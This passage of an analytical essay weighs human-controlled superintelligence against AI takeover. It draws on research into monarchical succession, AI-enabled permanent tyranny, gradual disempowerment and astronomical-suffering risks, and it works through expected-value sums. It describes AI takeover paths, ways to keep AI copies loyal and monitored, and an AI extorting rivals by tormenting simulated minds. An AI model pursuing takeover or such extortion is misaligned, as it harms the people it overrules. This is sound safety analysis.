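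Handovers are also dangerous in themselves. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes the death of a European monarch as a time of insecurity, and often of war, that ended only when the next one was established on the throne. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) compares 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800, and describes a dilemma that faces any autocrat. If he names no heir, his supporters have little reason to stay loyal as he ages, because they don't know who will reward them after his death. If he does name one, that person has a strong motive to get rid of him. The motive is weaker for a young son, who can wait decades for the throne, than for a brother close to the ruler's own age.

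| Who inherits | Monarchs | Share deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eldest son (primogeniture) | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Whoever the elite elects | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| The eldest brother (agnatic seniority) | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Monarchs count as deposed if domestic enemies murdered them or forced them out, or if they died in a civil war. Twelve states changed their succession rule during the period, which let Kokkonen and Sundell compare monarchs within the same state. This helped them check whether primogeniture looked safer only because kings who were already strong introduced it. After allowing for several other influences, they found that the risk of deposition was 66% lower under primogeniture than under election. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*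 reports similar results from a later study of 27 monarchies, in which primogeniture was also associated with fewer civil wars and longer dynasties.

With reigns of these lengths, a thousand years would include about 46 handovers under primogeniture and about 110 if brothers inherited. If each handover had the same 2% chance of producing a disastrous ruler, the chance of at least one would be roughly 60% in the first case and 89% in the second.

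These figures measure how safe monarchs were, not how well they ruled. Primogeniture also put the severely inbred Carlos II on the Spanish throne. Kokkonen and Sundell found that states with primogeniture were at first more likely to lose a monarch to a foreign enemy, perhaps because primogeniture produced inexperienced or incapable rulers. It became an advantage against foreign enemies only after 200 to 300 years.

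### Why tyrannies have ended

In book chapter extracts published by Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years before it lost a war, and milder leaders followed Stalin and Mao. Caplan concludes that a regime lasts only if its later leaders still believe in it. But while freer countries exist, a regime must let its future leaders learn from those countries or fall behind, and what those leaders see abroad weakens their belief. He therefore fears any technology that solves the problem of succession, and any movement towards world government.

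Caplan also guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising in the next thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He first published this guess in 2008, long before today's AI, and later repeated it on his blog, Bet On It.

Death may matter less for ordinary dictators. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) cites Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, probably because most dictators fall before old age can kill them. According to research that Kokkonen and Sundell cite, most authoritarian leaders who left office between 1946 and 2008 did so unconstitutionally, and members of the ruling elite organised more than two-thirds of those removals. Caplan's examples, Stalin and Mao, are unusual because they had already dealt with their rivals. A cure for ageing would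 therefore do little to keep most dictators in power unless they also had soldiers and officials who never turned on them.

A superintelligence might supply both, and it could remove most of the other things that have changed or ended regimes.

| Cause of change | Example | How advanced AI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign armies | The Allies defeated Nazi Germany | One power could rule the whole world |
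| Comparison with other countries | Soviet officials saw that people elsewhere were richer | There would be no other countries |
| The ruler's death | Deng Xiaoping relaxed Mao's system | The ruler could stop ageing or leave an AI in charge |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | The regime could ban research, or research could run out of major discoveries |
| Coups | Insiders removed many modern dictators | AI soldiers and officials might never defect |
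| Popular revolt | The French Revolution | Machines could watch everyone and easily defeat any uprising |

### How to keep values for a million years

Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution that already dominated the world could use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They assume only AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, not a superintelligence. They claim only that people could build such an institution.

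The institution would need an exact record of its values. A written text is a poor record, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it was a detailed computer copy of the ruler's brain or an AI that had questioned him for years about difficult cases. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) compares consulting such a mind to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

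Computer records decay, but error correction can reduce the damage almost to nothing. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1% chance of being wrong when the institution checks it, independently of the others. If the institution keeps three copies and trusts the majority, the chance of a wrong answer is about 1 in 3,400. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000, and with eleven about 1 in 2 billion. The copies have to be in different places, since an earthquake could destroy every computer in a building.

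Even if the original AI is stored perfectly, a working copy might not stay loyal, because it has to learn about the world to do its job and what it learns might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting AI systems to a version that has passed extensive tests. Before an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original mind, explain the situation to each in a different order, and let them discuss it or vote. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more and raise the alarm if one seemed to have changed. If some argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could stop them from hearing it or, in the extreme case, halt philosophy altogether.

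The same kind of AI would run the army, the police and the power stations, so people couldn't bring the institution down by refusing to work. The institution could also assign an AI to watch each person full-time. According to Finnveden and colleagues, in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power at least roughly equal to that of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times world output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be about 7% of world output. Much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution mainly has to stop people from building weapons that rival its own or leaving for parts of space that it doesn't control.

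MacAskill thinks a dictator might not need surveillance, because he could design the next generation to approve of him. He also imagines Stalin copying his own mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Such a regime might not be stable. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people partly want things for themselves, so copies of one person could come into conflict. Each Stalin might want to be the one in charge, and each copy would be an heir of the ruler's own age, the worst kind for a ruler to have. An AI that served a single Stalin would avoid this problem if it really was loyal.

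A regime also wouldn't need all these methods from the start. Forethought describes a government that can secure its power for ten years, uses those years to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. If each period has a 5% chance of failure, the regime has about a 36% chance of surviving twenty periods, which would total more than ten million years. Twenty periods of ten years each would total only two centuries.

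In this way, a succession of rulers could end with a permanent one. Finnveden and colleagues observe that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. Suppose again that 2% of rulers are disastrous. If every ruler is equally likely to make their rule permanent, the permanent ruler has a 2% chance of being disastrous. If disastrous rulers are ten times as likely as others to make their rule permanent, the chance is about 17%.

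### Doubts about permanence

Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less sure that AI systems can be kept loyal, because they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about a society that stays on Earth and stops developing, since it would rarely face anything new.

The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software can too, but it changes and "consistently rots."

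Software is a better example than firms and cities, which keep replacing their people and can't restart their founders from a stored copy. A program can stop working even though its code is the same, because everything around it has changed. A perfectly preserved doctrine could fail in a similar way. An AI committed in 2050 to protecting "the family" might have to decide, ten thousand years later, whether six copies of one mind are a family. The original text wouldn't settle the question, and a stored mind would first have to learn about a world its makers hadn't foreseen.

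Hanson also doubts that any single power will take over the world, but this doubt matters less if one controller already has a superintelligence. He adds that even a power that did take over would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, but that would do little for the people living under it before then.

Another reason for doubt, which Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, is that almost nobody may choose to build an institution whose goal they couldn't later change. But a ruler who wants to keep the right to change the goal may still deny that right to everyone else.

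### A ruler who lives for centuries

The regime's values would be only as stable as the ruler's. People's goals change with age and health, under social pressure, and when they hear new facts or arguments. A ruler who had stopped ageing would avoid some of these changes, but he would live long enough for small ones to add up. Suppose he alters his own mind once a decade, and each new version keeps 99% of the previous one's values. After a thousand years he would have about 37% of the values he started with, even if he had approved every change.

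Herd expects a secure ruler to change mostly for the better. Forethought is less hopeful, because moral progress often depends on open debate, and a dictator never has to justify his opinions or hear anyone else's.

A ruler who could edit his own mind could also stop himself from changing. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who makes himself permanently certain of his faith, whatever the evidence. Someone else might choose to obey a favourite teacher and make the wish to obey permanent. A ruler's views could also drift for two hundred years before he fixed whatever he happened to believe at the time.

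If a human ruler's only adviser is an AI, the AI could shape his values without ever disobeying him. He would hear the arguments only once, in an order the AI chooses, whereas stored copies of a mind could hear them in different orders. If another order would have led him to opposite values, it is hard to say whether he or the AI is in control.

### Control in name only

Whole societies could lose control in a similar way, with nobody seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that even incremental improvements in AI could erode human influence over the main systems of society, and that this could amount to an existential catastrophe. Present trends and incentives could be enough to cause it, without a hostile AI or any single breakthrough.

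People could lose control gradually, through decisions that are each sensible and, at first, reversible. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers may undercut a rival that waits for a manager's approval. A ministry that lets AI draft its regulations can act faster than one that doesn't. After thousands of such decisions, people may no longer understand the system well enough to know what to reverse, and the system may no longer depend on their work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one route to this outcome, in which AI takes over paid work until people can't afford basic necessities. Because many AI systems contribute to the harm, switching off any one of them may not stop it.

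AI systems' speed would make them harder to supervise. Finnveden and colleagues quote Hanson's suggestion that a typical computer copy of a person might live through a thousand years for each of ours. At that rate, it would do about eleven months' thinking while a human ruler slept for eight hours. If the ruler reviewed ten decisions a day while his AI systems made a billion a year, he would see about one in 270,000 of them.

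In this kind of future, human control is no longer clearly distinct from an unaligned superintelligence. Each AI may do exactly what its user intends, yet no human chose the system's overall direction, and humans can't correct it. In Bales's terms, humanity would be disenfranchised without a takeover. The result might look more like Christiano's automated PepsiCo, which still pursues profit after people have stopped mattering to it, than like a tyranny or a universe of paperclips.

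People could test whether they are in control by giving an order that goes against the system's incentives, such as to close a very profitable industry, and seeing whether the machines carry it out. But if everything people know about that industry comes from the same machines, they may never think to give the order.

Gradual loss of control also weakens the case for preferring human rule. If people had a 10% chance each century of permanently losing control to AI, they would have about a 35% chance of keeping it for a thousand years, but less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of keeping it for ten thousand. Human control would then mostly postpone AI rule. The delay could still be very valuable if people used it to learn how to give AI better values.

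*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Interruptions seem quite possible. Millions of unemployed voters might stop the process while elections still mattered, or a severe enough crisis might end the investment that drives it. A single ruler with no competitors would also face less pressure to delegate than a company does, although he might do it out of laziness. So rule by one person probably carries less danger of gradual loss of control than competition among many people and firms, but more danger of permanent tyranny.

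### Preventing drift without preserving mistakes

Anything that stops good values from decaying can also stop bad ones from improving. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the first controller's values are good. If the controller freezes them, the chance that society has good values stays at 80% forever. If the controller lets them change, and in each century good values have a 2% chance of turning bad and bad values a 2% chance of turning good, the 80% falls slowly towards 50%. In the long run, allowing change would be better only if bad values were more than four times as likely to turn good in a given century as good values were to turn bad.

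If the first controller is instead a usurper with only a 20% chance of good values, change is better in the long run unless good values decay more than four times as often as bad ones improve. But a usurper has little reason to allow change, because almost everyone thinks their own values are good. MacAskill notes that leaving those values open to change can seem reckless even to a decent person, since a fascist regime might take over later.

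Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every change except those that come from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. It could guarantee some basic rights and leave most other questions open. People could first make society safe and then decide over hundreds of years what else to make permanent. In a passage that Overcoming Bias quotes, MacAskill describes the underlying problem as a lock-in paradox, in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

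Hanson thinks a central power strong enough to protect debate and limit competition between countries might also be strong enough to impose its own values permanently, which is the outcome it is supposed to prevent. Its founders would also have to decide in advance whose votes and whose reflection counted. Had Europeans made that decision in 1700, they would probably have given the vote only to men with property, and the machines would still be enforcing that rule today.

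## How the risk of vast suffering changes the answer

Human control of a superintelligence could lead to a good future most of the time, but its worst outcomes could still be worse than those of an unaligned one. How much this matters depends partly on what the unaligned superintelligence would do. A paperclip maximiser that killed everyone would end human suffering, but it might then create far more minds than it destroyed and give them terrible lives.

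### Suffering as a side effect

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) describe how an AI with no interest in hurting anyone could still cause vast suffering. It would need workers, such as robots to build its factories. Pain guides the behaviour of many kinds of animals, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to make a creature avoid damage. If the AI used pain for the same reason, it could build billions of workers that feel it.

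The AI might not give them pleasure as well. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as running away, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. A worker whose owner supplies everything it needs for its job might have little use for positive emotions.

An AI might also simulate people to learn how they behave. If the simulations were detailed enough to be conscious, it could run any experiment on them and then delete them, which Bostrom calls mind crime. It could simulate the evolution of life, including the hunger and predation, to estimate how common aliens are. Brian Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, warns that brains and ecosystems may be too complex to study with simple models, so the AI might have to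 run huge numbers of detailed ones.

An AI that is indifferent to suffering could still cause it deliberately in a conflict. If it met a rival that cared about suffering, it could create minds and torment them, or threaten to, until the rival gave in. It would have a reason to make the torment as bad as possible, because a worse threat is harder to refuse.

*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argues that suffering is unlikely to be a common side effect. It argues that suffering probably exists because it was useful to evolution, and that a mind built from scratch for some other purpose wouldn't inherit it. The ideal cow for meat production, for example, is a heap of muscle and fat cells that feels nothing. Tomasik similarly argues that once paperclip factories are running, simple machines can repeat the same steps forever with only a few intelligent supervisors.

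This is plausible for a finished factory. It is less convincing for exploration or war, where workers keep meeting situations nobody planned for. It also doesn't apply to a simulation meant to show how people behave when they suffer, since removing the suffering would spoil the experiment.

### Tomasik's estimates

Tomasik tried to compare how much suffering a rogue AI and a human-inspired AI would cause. His estimates are in arbitrary units, with negative numbers for suffering caused and positive numbers for suffering prevented.

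| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and the AI's own internal processes | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Projects that people would consider crazy or extreme | −10 | – |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Wild animals and simulated nature | – | −3.2 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | – | −15 |
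| Unknown ways to create more universe | −100 | −70 |
| Unknown ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

Tomasik calls these numbers made up and says the analysis has "huge error bars", so the small difference between the totals means nothing. That difference also depends heavily on the strangest entries. Without the guesses about creating more universe, the totals are −110 and −158. If the rogue AI instead wanted to minimise something, such as cancer, Tomasik thinks it might try to shrink the universe. That would change the rogue AI's entry for creating more universe from −100 to about +50, and its total to −60.

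Sadists account for only 15 units of the suffering under human-inspired AI. The largest entry is for simulations that people want for other reasons, such as violent games with conscious monsters to kill, or a simulated party where spiders eat insects on the ceiling. Human empathy would make experiments more humane, but people also want a universe full of life, which means more minds that can suffer, whereas paperclips need no further attention once made.

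If Tomasik's proportions are roughly right, a kind ruler could still preside over a great deal of misery without ever noticing it. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* raises the same worry about AI aligned with present-day values, because such AI could make their faults permanent.

### Near misses

Partial alignment could lead to more suffering than no alignment. An AI with random goals has little reason to fill space with creatures like us, but one that almost shares human values might well do so and then treat them badly.

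An essay on near misses from the website Reducing Suffering gives two examples. In one, people build an AI that understands everything they value, but a stray error reverses the sign of its goal, and the AI fills the universe with whatever people would hate most. This is a toy example, and engineers could guard against it with error-correcting memory or by having separate teams specify the goal. But people do make mistakes of this kind. In 2016, an employee of Hillary Clinton's campaign meant to warn a colleague that an email was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", which helped hackers get into the campaign chairman's account, whereas typing gibberish would have done no harm.

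In the other example, people ask for as many happy minds as possible, but the AI gets the design slightly wrong, and the minds suffer from severe depression or other mental illnesses. Each unit of computing power would produce much less suffering than in the first example, because the AI isn't trying to cause it, but these minds could fill the universe.

An AI could also copy a human value that people would later have abandoned. Sotala and Gloor mention that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams. An AI that learned its values from them might have considered the pain justified.

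The essay compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve, on which a tax raises no money at a rate of 0% or 100% but some at rates in between. A near miss would be very unlikely if nobody did any alignment research, because the AI's goals would be nowhere near human values, and impossible if alignment were perfect. The risk is highest somewhere in between, and nobody knows whether present research is approaching that point or has passed it.

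The essay doesn't conclude that near misses cause the most suffering overall. An AI that had learned most of our values might know to avoid the worst agonies, such as torture, while a paperclip maximiser would readily run painful simulations. A near miss might also misunderstand consciousness and create far fewer conscious minds than people would. If Davidson is right about AI that absorbs some human decency, many near misses would also produce a lot of value.

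Near misses are a reason to prefer human control to an AI that is only slightly unaligned. Tomasik points out that people who could still correct the AI would probably see that something had gone wrong and fix it. But this works only if the controller notices the victims and cares about them, and a ruler who thinks digital minds can't suffer would not.

The sign error is a particular problem for people who want to prevent suffering. Suppose the future would normally contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Teaching an AI to minimise suffering can then prevent at most that millionth, but if the sign flips, the AI will create as much as it can. By this crude calculation, teaching the AI this goal does more expected harm than good if the chance of a flip is above one in a million.

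One response is to build AI so that its failures are less terrible. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-Focused AI Safety*, argues that avoiding very bad outcomes might be much easier than getting everything right. Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an AI a simple fallback goal to use if its main goal fails a safety check. They warn against making the fallback goal the reduction of suffering, because rival AIs could then create suffering to make it obey. They also discuss Yudkowsky's proposal never to give an AI a complete description of human values, so that it wouldn't contain the information needed to work out their opposite.

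### A break-even sum

The more likely a cruel human ruler is, the less bad that ruler's future has to be for extinction to be preferable. Let extinction be worth 0, a good human future 1, and a cruel human future −*k*, and let *p* be the probability of the cruel future. The expected value of human control is then (1 − *p*) − *p* × *k*. Human control is better than extinction only if *k* is below (1 − *p*)/*p*.

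| Chance of a cruel future (*p*) | Human control is better than extinction if *k* is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 2% | 49 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |

A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026) guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, but raised this to about 10% for a "god-emperor", arguing that power attracts psychopaths. If every ruler with more sadism than empathy created a cruel future and no other ruler did, the limit on *k* would fall from 99 for a person chosen at random to 9 for a god-emperor.

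The formula changes if an unaligned AI could produce the same cruel future. Let *q* be the probability that it does, and suppose the AI's future is otherwise worth 0. The expected value of AI control is then −*q* × *k*, and human control is better if *k* is below (1 − *p*)/(*p* − *q*), where *p* − *q* is the extra risk of cruelty under human control. If *p* is 2% and *q* is 0.5%, the limit on *k* is about 65 instead of 49. If *q* is at least as large as *p*, human control is better however bad the cruel future is.

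Near misses can therefore reverse the answer. Suppose one unaligned AI in ten is a near miss and one near miss in twenty creates a cruel future, so *q* is 0.5%. If alignment research improves but still fails, and half of all unaligned AIs become near misses, *q* rises to 2.5%. That is higher than a *p* of 2%, so human control is better for every value of *k*.

The AI's other futures may also be worth something, for instance if its machines enjoy their lives. If they are worth 0.25 each, and *p* and *q* are again 2% and 0.5%, the limit on *k* falls from 65 to about 49. The two kinds of cruel future may also differ in how bad they are. A 5% chance of an AI future one-tenth as bad as a cruel ruler's affects the sum as much as a 0.5% chance of one that is equally bad.

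*Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* gives reasons to expect less deliberate cruelty from an AI than from a human. But painful simulations, extortion and near misses could still make *q* larger than *p*.

### What each ethical standard puts into the sum

For people now alive, extinction means losing the rest of their lives, so a value of 0 stands for death and 1 for a long, good life. Most people accept that some lives fall below 0. In a study that Sotala and Gloor cite, a majority of seriously ill hospital patients said being unable to get out of bed or relying on a feeding tube would be worse than death.

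A cruel ruler might not be cruel to everybody. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a ruler who would torment 5% of people and give the rest decent lives. The average person then has a 0.1% chance of being tormented. Judging only by their own prospects, they should prefer human control to death unless torment is more than 999 times as bad as a good life is good. For someone in a group the ruler would certainly target, the chance is 2% and the threshold falls to 49 times. These two people could reasonably make different choices even if they agreed about everything else.

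Judging outcomes by total welfare gives people now alive very little weight. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* describes a common argument that any loss to them is negligible compared with the loss of all future generations. By this standard, a future under a cruel ruler is worse than extinction only if his victims' suffering outweighs all the happiness elsewhere in that future.

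Even then, *k* might be small. Sotala and Gloor explain that a classical utilitarian considers 10²⁰ miserable lives as bad as 10²⁰ happy lives are good. On this view, if a cruel ruler would create as many miserable lives as a good one would create happy lives, and the feelings are equally intense, *k* is 1. Human control is then better than extinction if *p* is below 50%.

*k* becomes large if a sadist designs minds to suffer as intensely as possible, while a good ruler fills space with ordinary happy people. If the victims' suffering is a hundred times as intense as those people's happiness, *k* is 100 and human control is worse than extinction once *p* is above about 1%. But a good ruler could also create minds capable of much greater happiness. Sotala and Gloor cite an argument by Carl Shulman that if pleasure and pain take the same energy to produce, even a slight preference for pleasure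 could make the total positive. This argument only works if someone is free to create the pleasure, and a cruel ruler with absolute power could forbid it.

The answer changes most for someone who gives priority to preventing suffering. *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* calls such views downside-focused, meaning that they mainly aim to reduce what is bad. A moderate version might count each unit of suffering twenty times as heavily as a unit of happiness. If *k* would otherwise be 1, this weighting raises it to 20, and human control is then better than extinction only if *p* is below about 4.8%.

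A stricter version gives happiness no positive value. Only the suffering in a good human future then counts, and there could be an enormous amount of it. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them had a hellish life, there would be 10¹⁶ victims, tens of thousands of times the number of people who have ever lived. By this standard, human control would be better than an unaligned AI only if it caused less suffering.

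### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

Some people think no finite *k* is large enough. Sotala and Gloor quote the philosopher David Pearce, who holds that no amount of happiness for some could justify Auschwitz. Similarly, Tomasik writes in a summary of his beliefs on the website Reducing Suffering that everyday pains don't really matter, but that no amount of pleasure can outweigh extreme agony, such as being conscious while a predator tears you open. He gives this kind of concern 90% of the weight among his altruistic values and 10% to things like happiness, love and knowledge.

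An infinite *k* makes everything else in the comparison irrelevant. If the chance of a cruel future is even one in a trillion higher under human control, extinction is better, even if a wonderful future is otherwise certain. The reverse holds if the chance is higher under the AI. The same view seems to recommend ending the world painlessly tonight, since somebody will be in agony tomorrow. Its supporters could add an absolute rule against killing, but their conclusions would then depend heavily on that rule.

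Most people also accept small risks of agony in their own lives. People who drive to a party take a tiny chance of burning to death in a crash, and few of them think the party has to be infinitely good to justify the risk. This suggests that *k* is finite for them. However, the driver chooses the risk and enjoys the party, whereas a cruel ruler's victims would get none of the benefits that made the gamble attractive to others. This is a good reason to use a higher *k* than people would accept for themselves, but it doesn't make *k* infinite.

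So a finite *k* is defensible, but no argument determines what it should be. Someone who chooses 10 and someone who chooses 1,000 could agree on every fact and probability in this comparison and still disagree about whether human control is preferable.

### Choosing with guessed probabilities

The probabilities are no easier to settle. Tomasik thinks there is a 52% chance that human-controlled AI would cause less suffering than uncontrolled AI, but says that most of the numbers in his summary are quick guesses. Stafforini, in *My beliefs, updated*, gives nearly the same claim a 5% chance. He is therefore almost sure that human control would not mean less suffering, while Tomasik is close to undecided. (Someone could agree with Stafforini and still prefer human control because of the happiness it would bring.)

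Most of the expected harm may also come from the least likely cases. Suppose the 2% chance of a cruel future is split into a 1.9% chance of one with a *k* of 1 and a 0.1% chance of one with a *k* of 1,000. The expected loss from cruelty is 0.019 + 1, or about 1.02, which is slightly more than the 0.98 expected from good futures, so extinction is slightly better. But if the worst case has only a 0.05% chance and the milder one 1.95%, the expected loss falls to about 0.52 and human control is clearly better. Nobody can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.05% chance for an event that has never happened.

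A rule that ignores probabilities doesn't avoid this problem. Under the maximin rule, we choose the action with the best worst case. Bostrom rejected the rule because he took extinction to be the worst case, so following it would mean enjoying ourselves as if extinction were certain. Sotala and Gloor reply that some outcomes are worse than extinction, and that it is sensible to use the rule to avoid those. But a sadist with a superintelligence and an AI with a reversed goal could each make the universe about as bad as physics allows. If both are possible, maximin gives no reason to prefer human or AI control, and we have to ask which of the two outcomes is more likely.

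It would be unreasonable to accept extinction, which can't be undone, because of a calculation that changes sign when one guess is halved, or to treat an unmeasured risk as zero. The formula is more useful for finding which changes would make the biggest difference. With *q* at 0.5%, reducing *p* from 2% to 1% raises the limit on *k* from about 65 to 198. Keeping cruel people away from a superintelligence would therefore make human control acceptable to many more people, including some who care much more about suffering than about happiness. Sotala and Gloor recommend seeking measures that reduce the risk of vast suffering without increasing the risk of extinction, because people with very different values of *k* could all support them.
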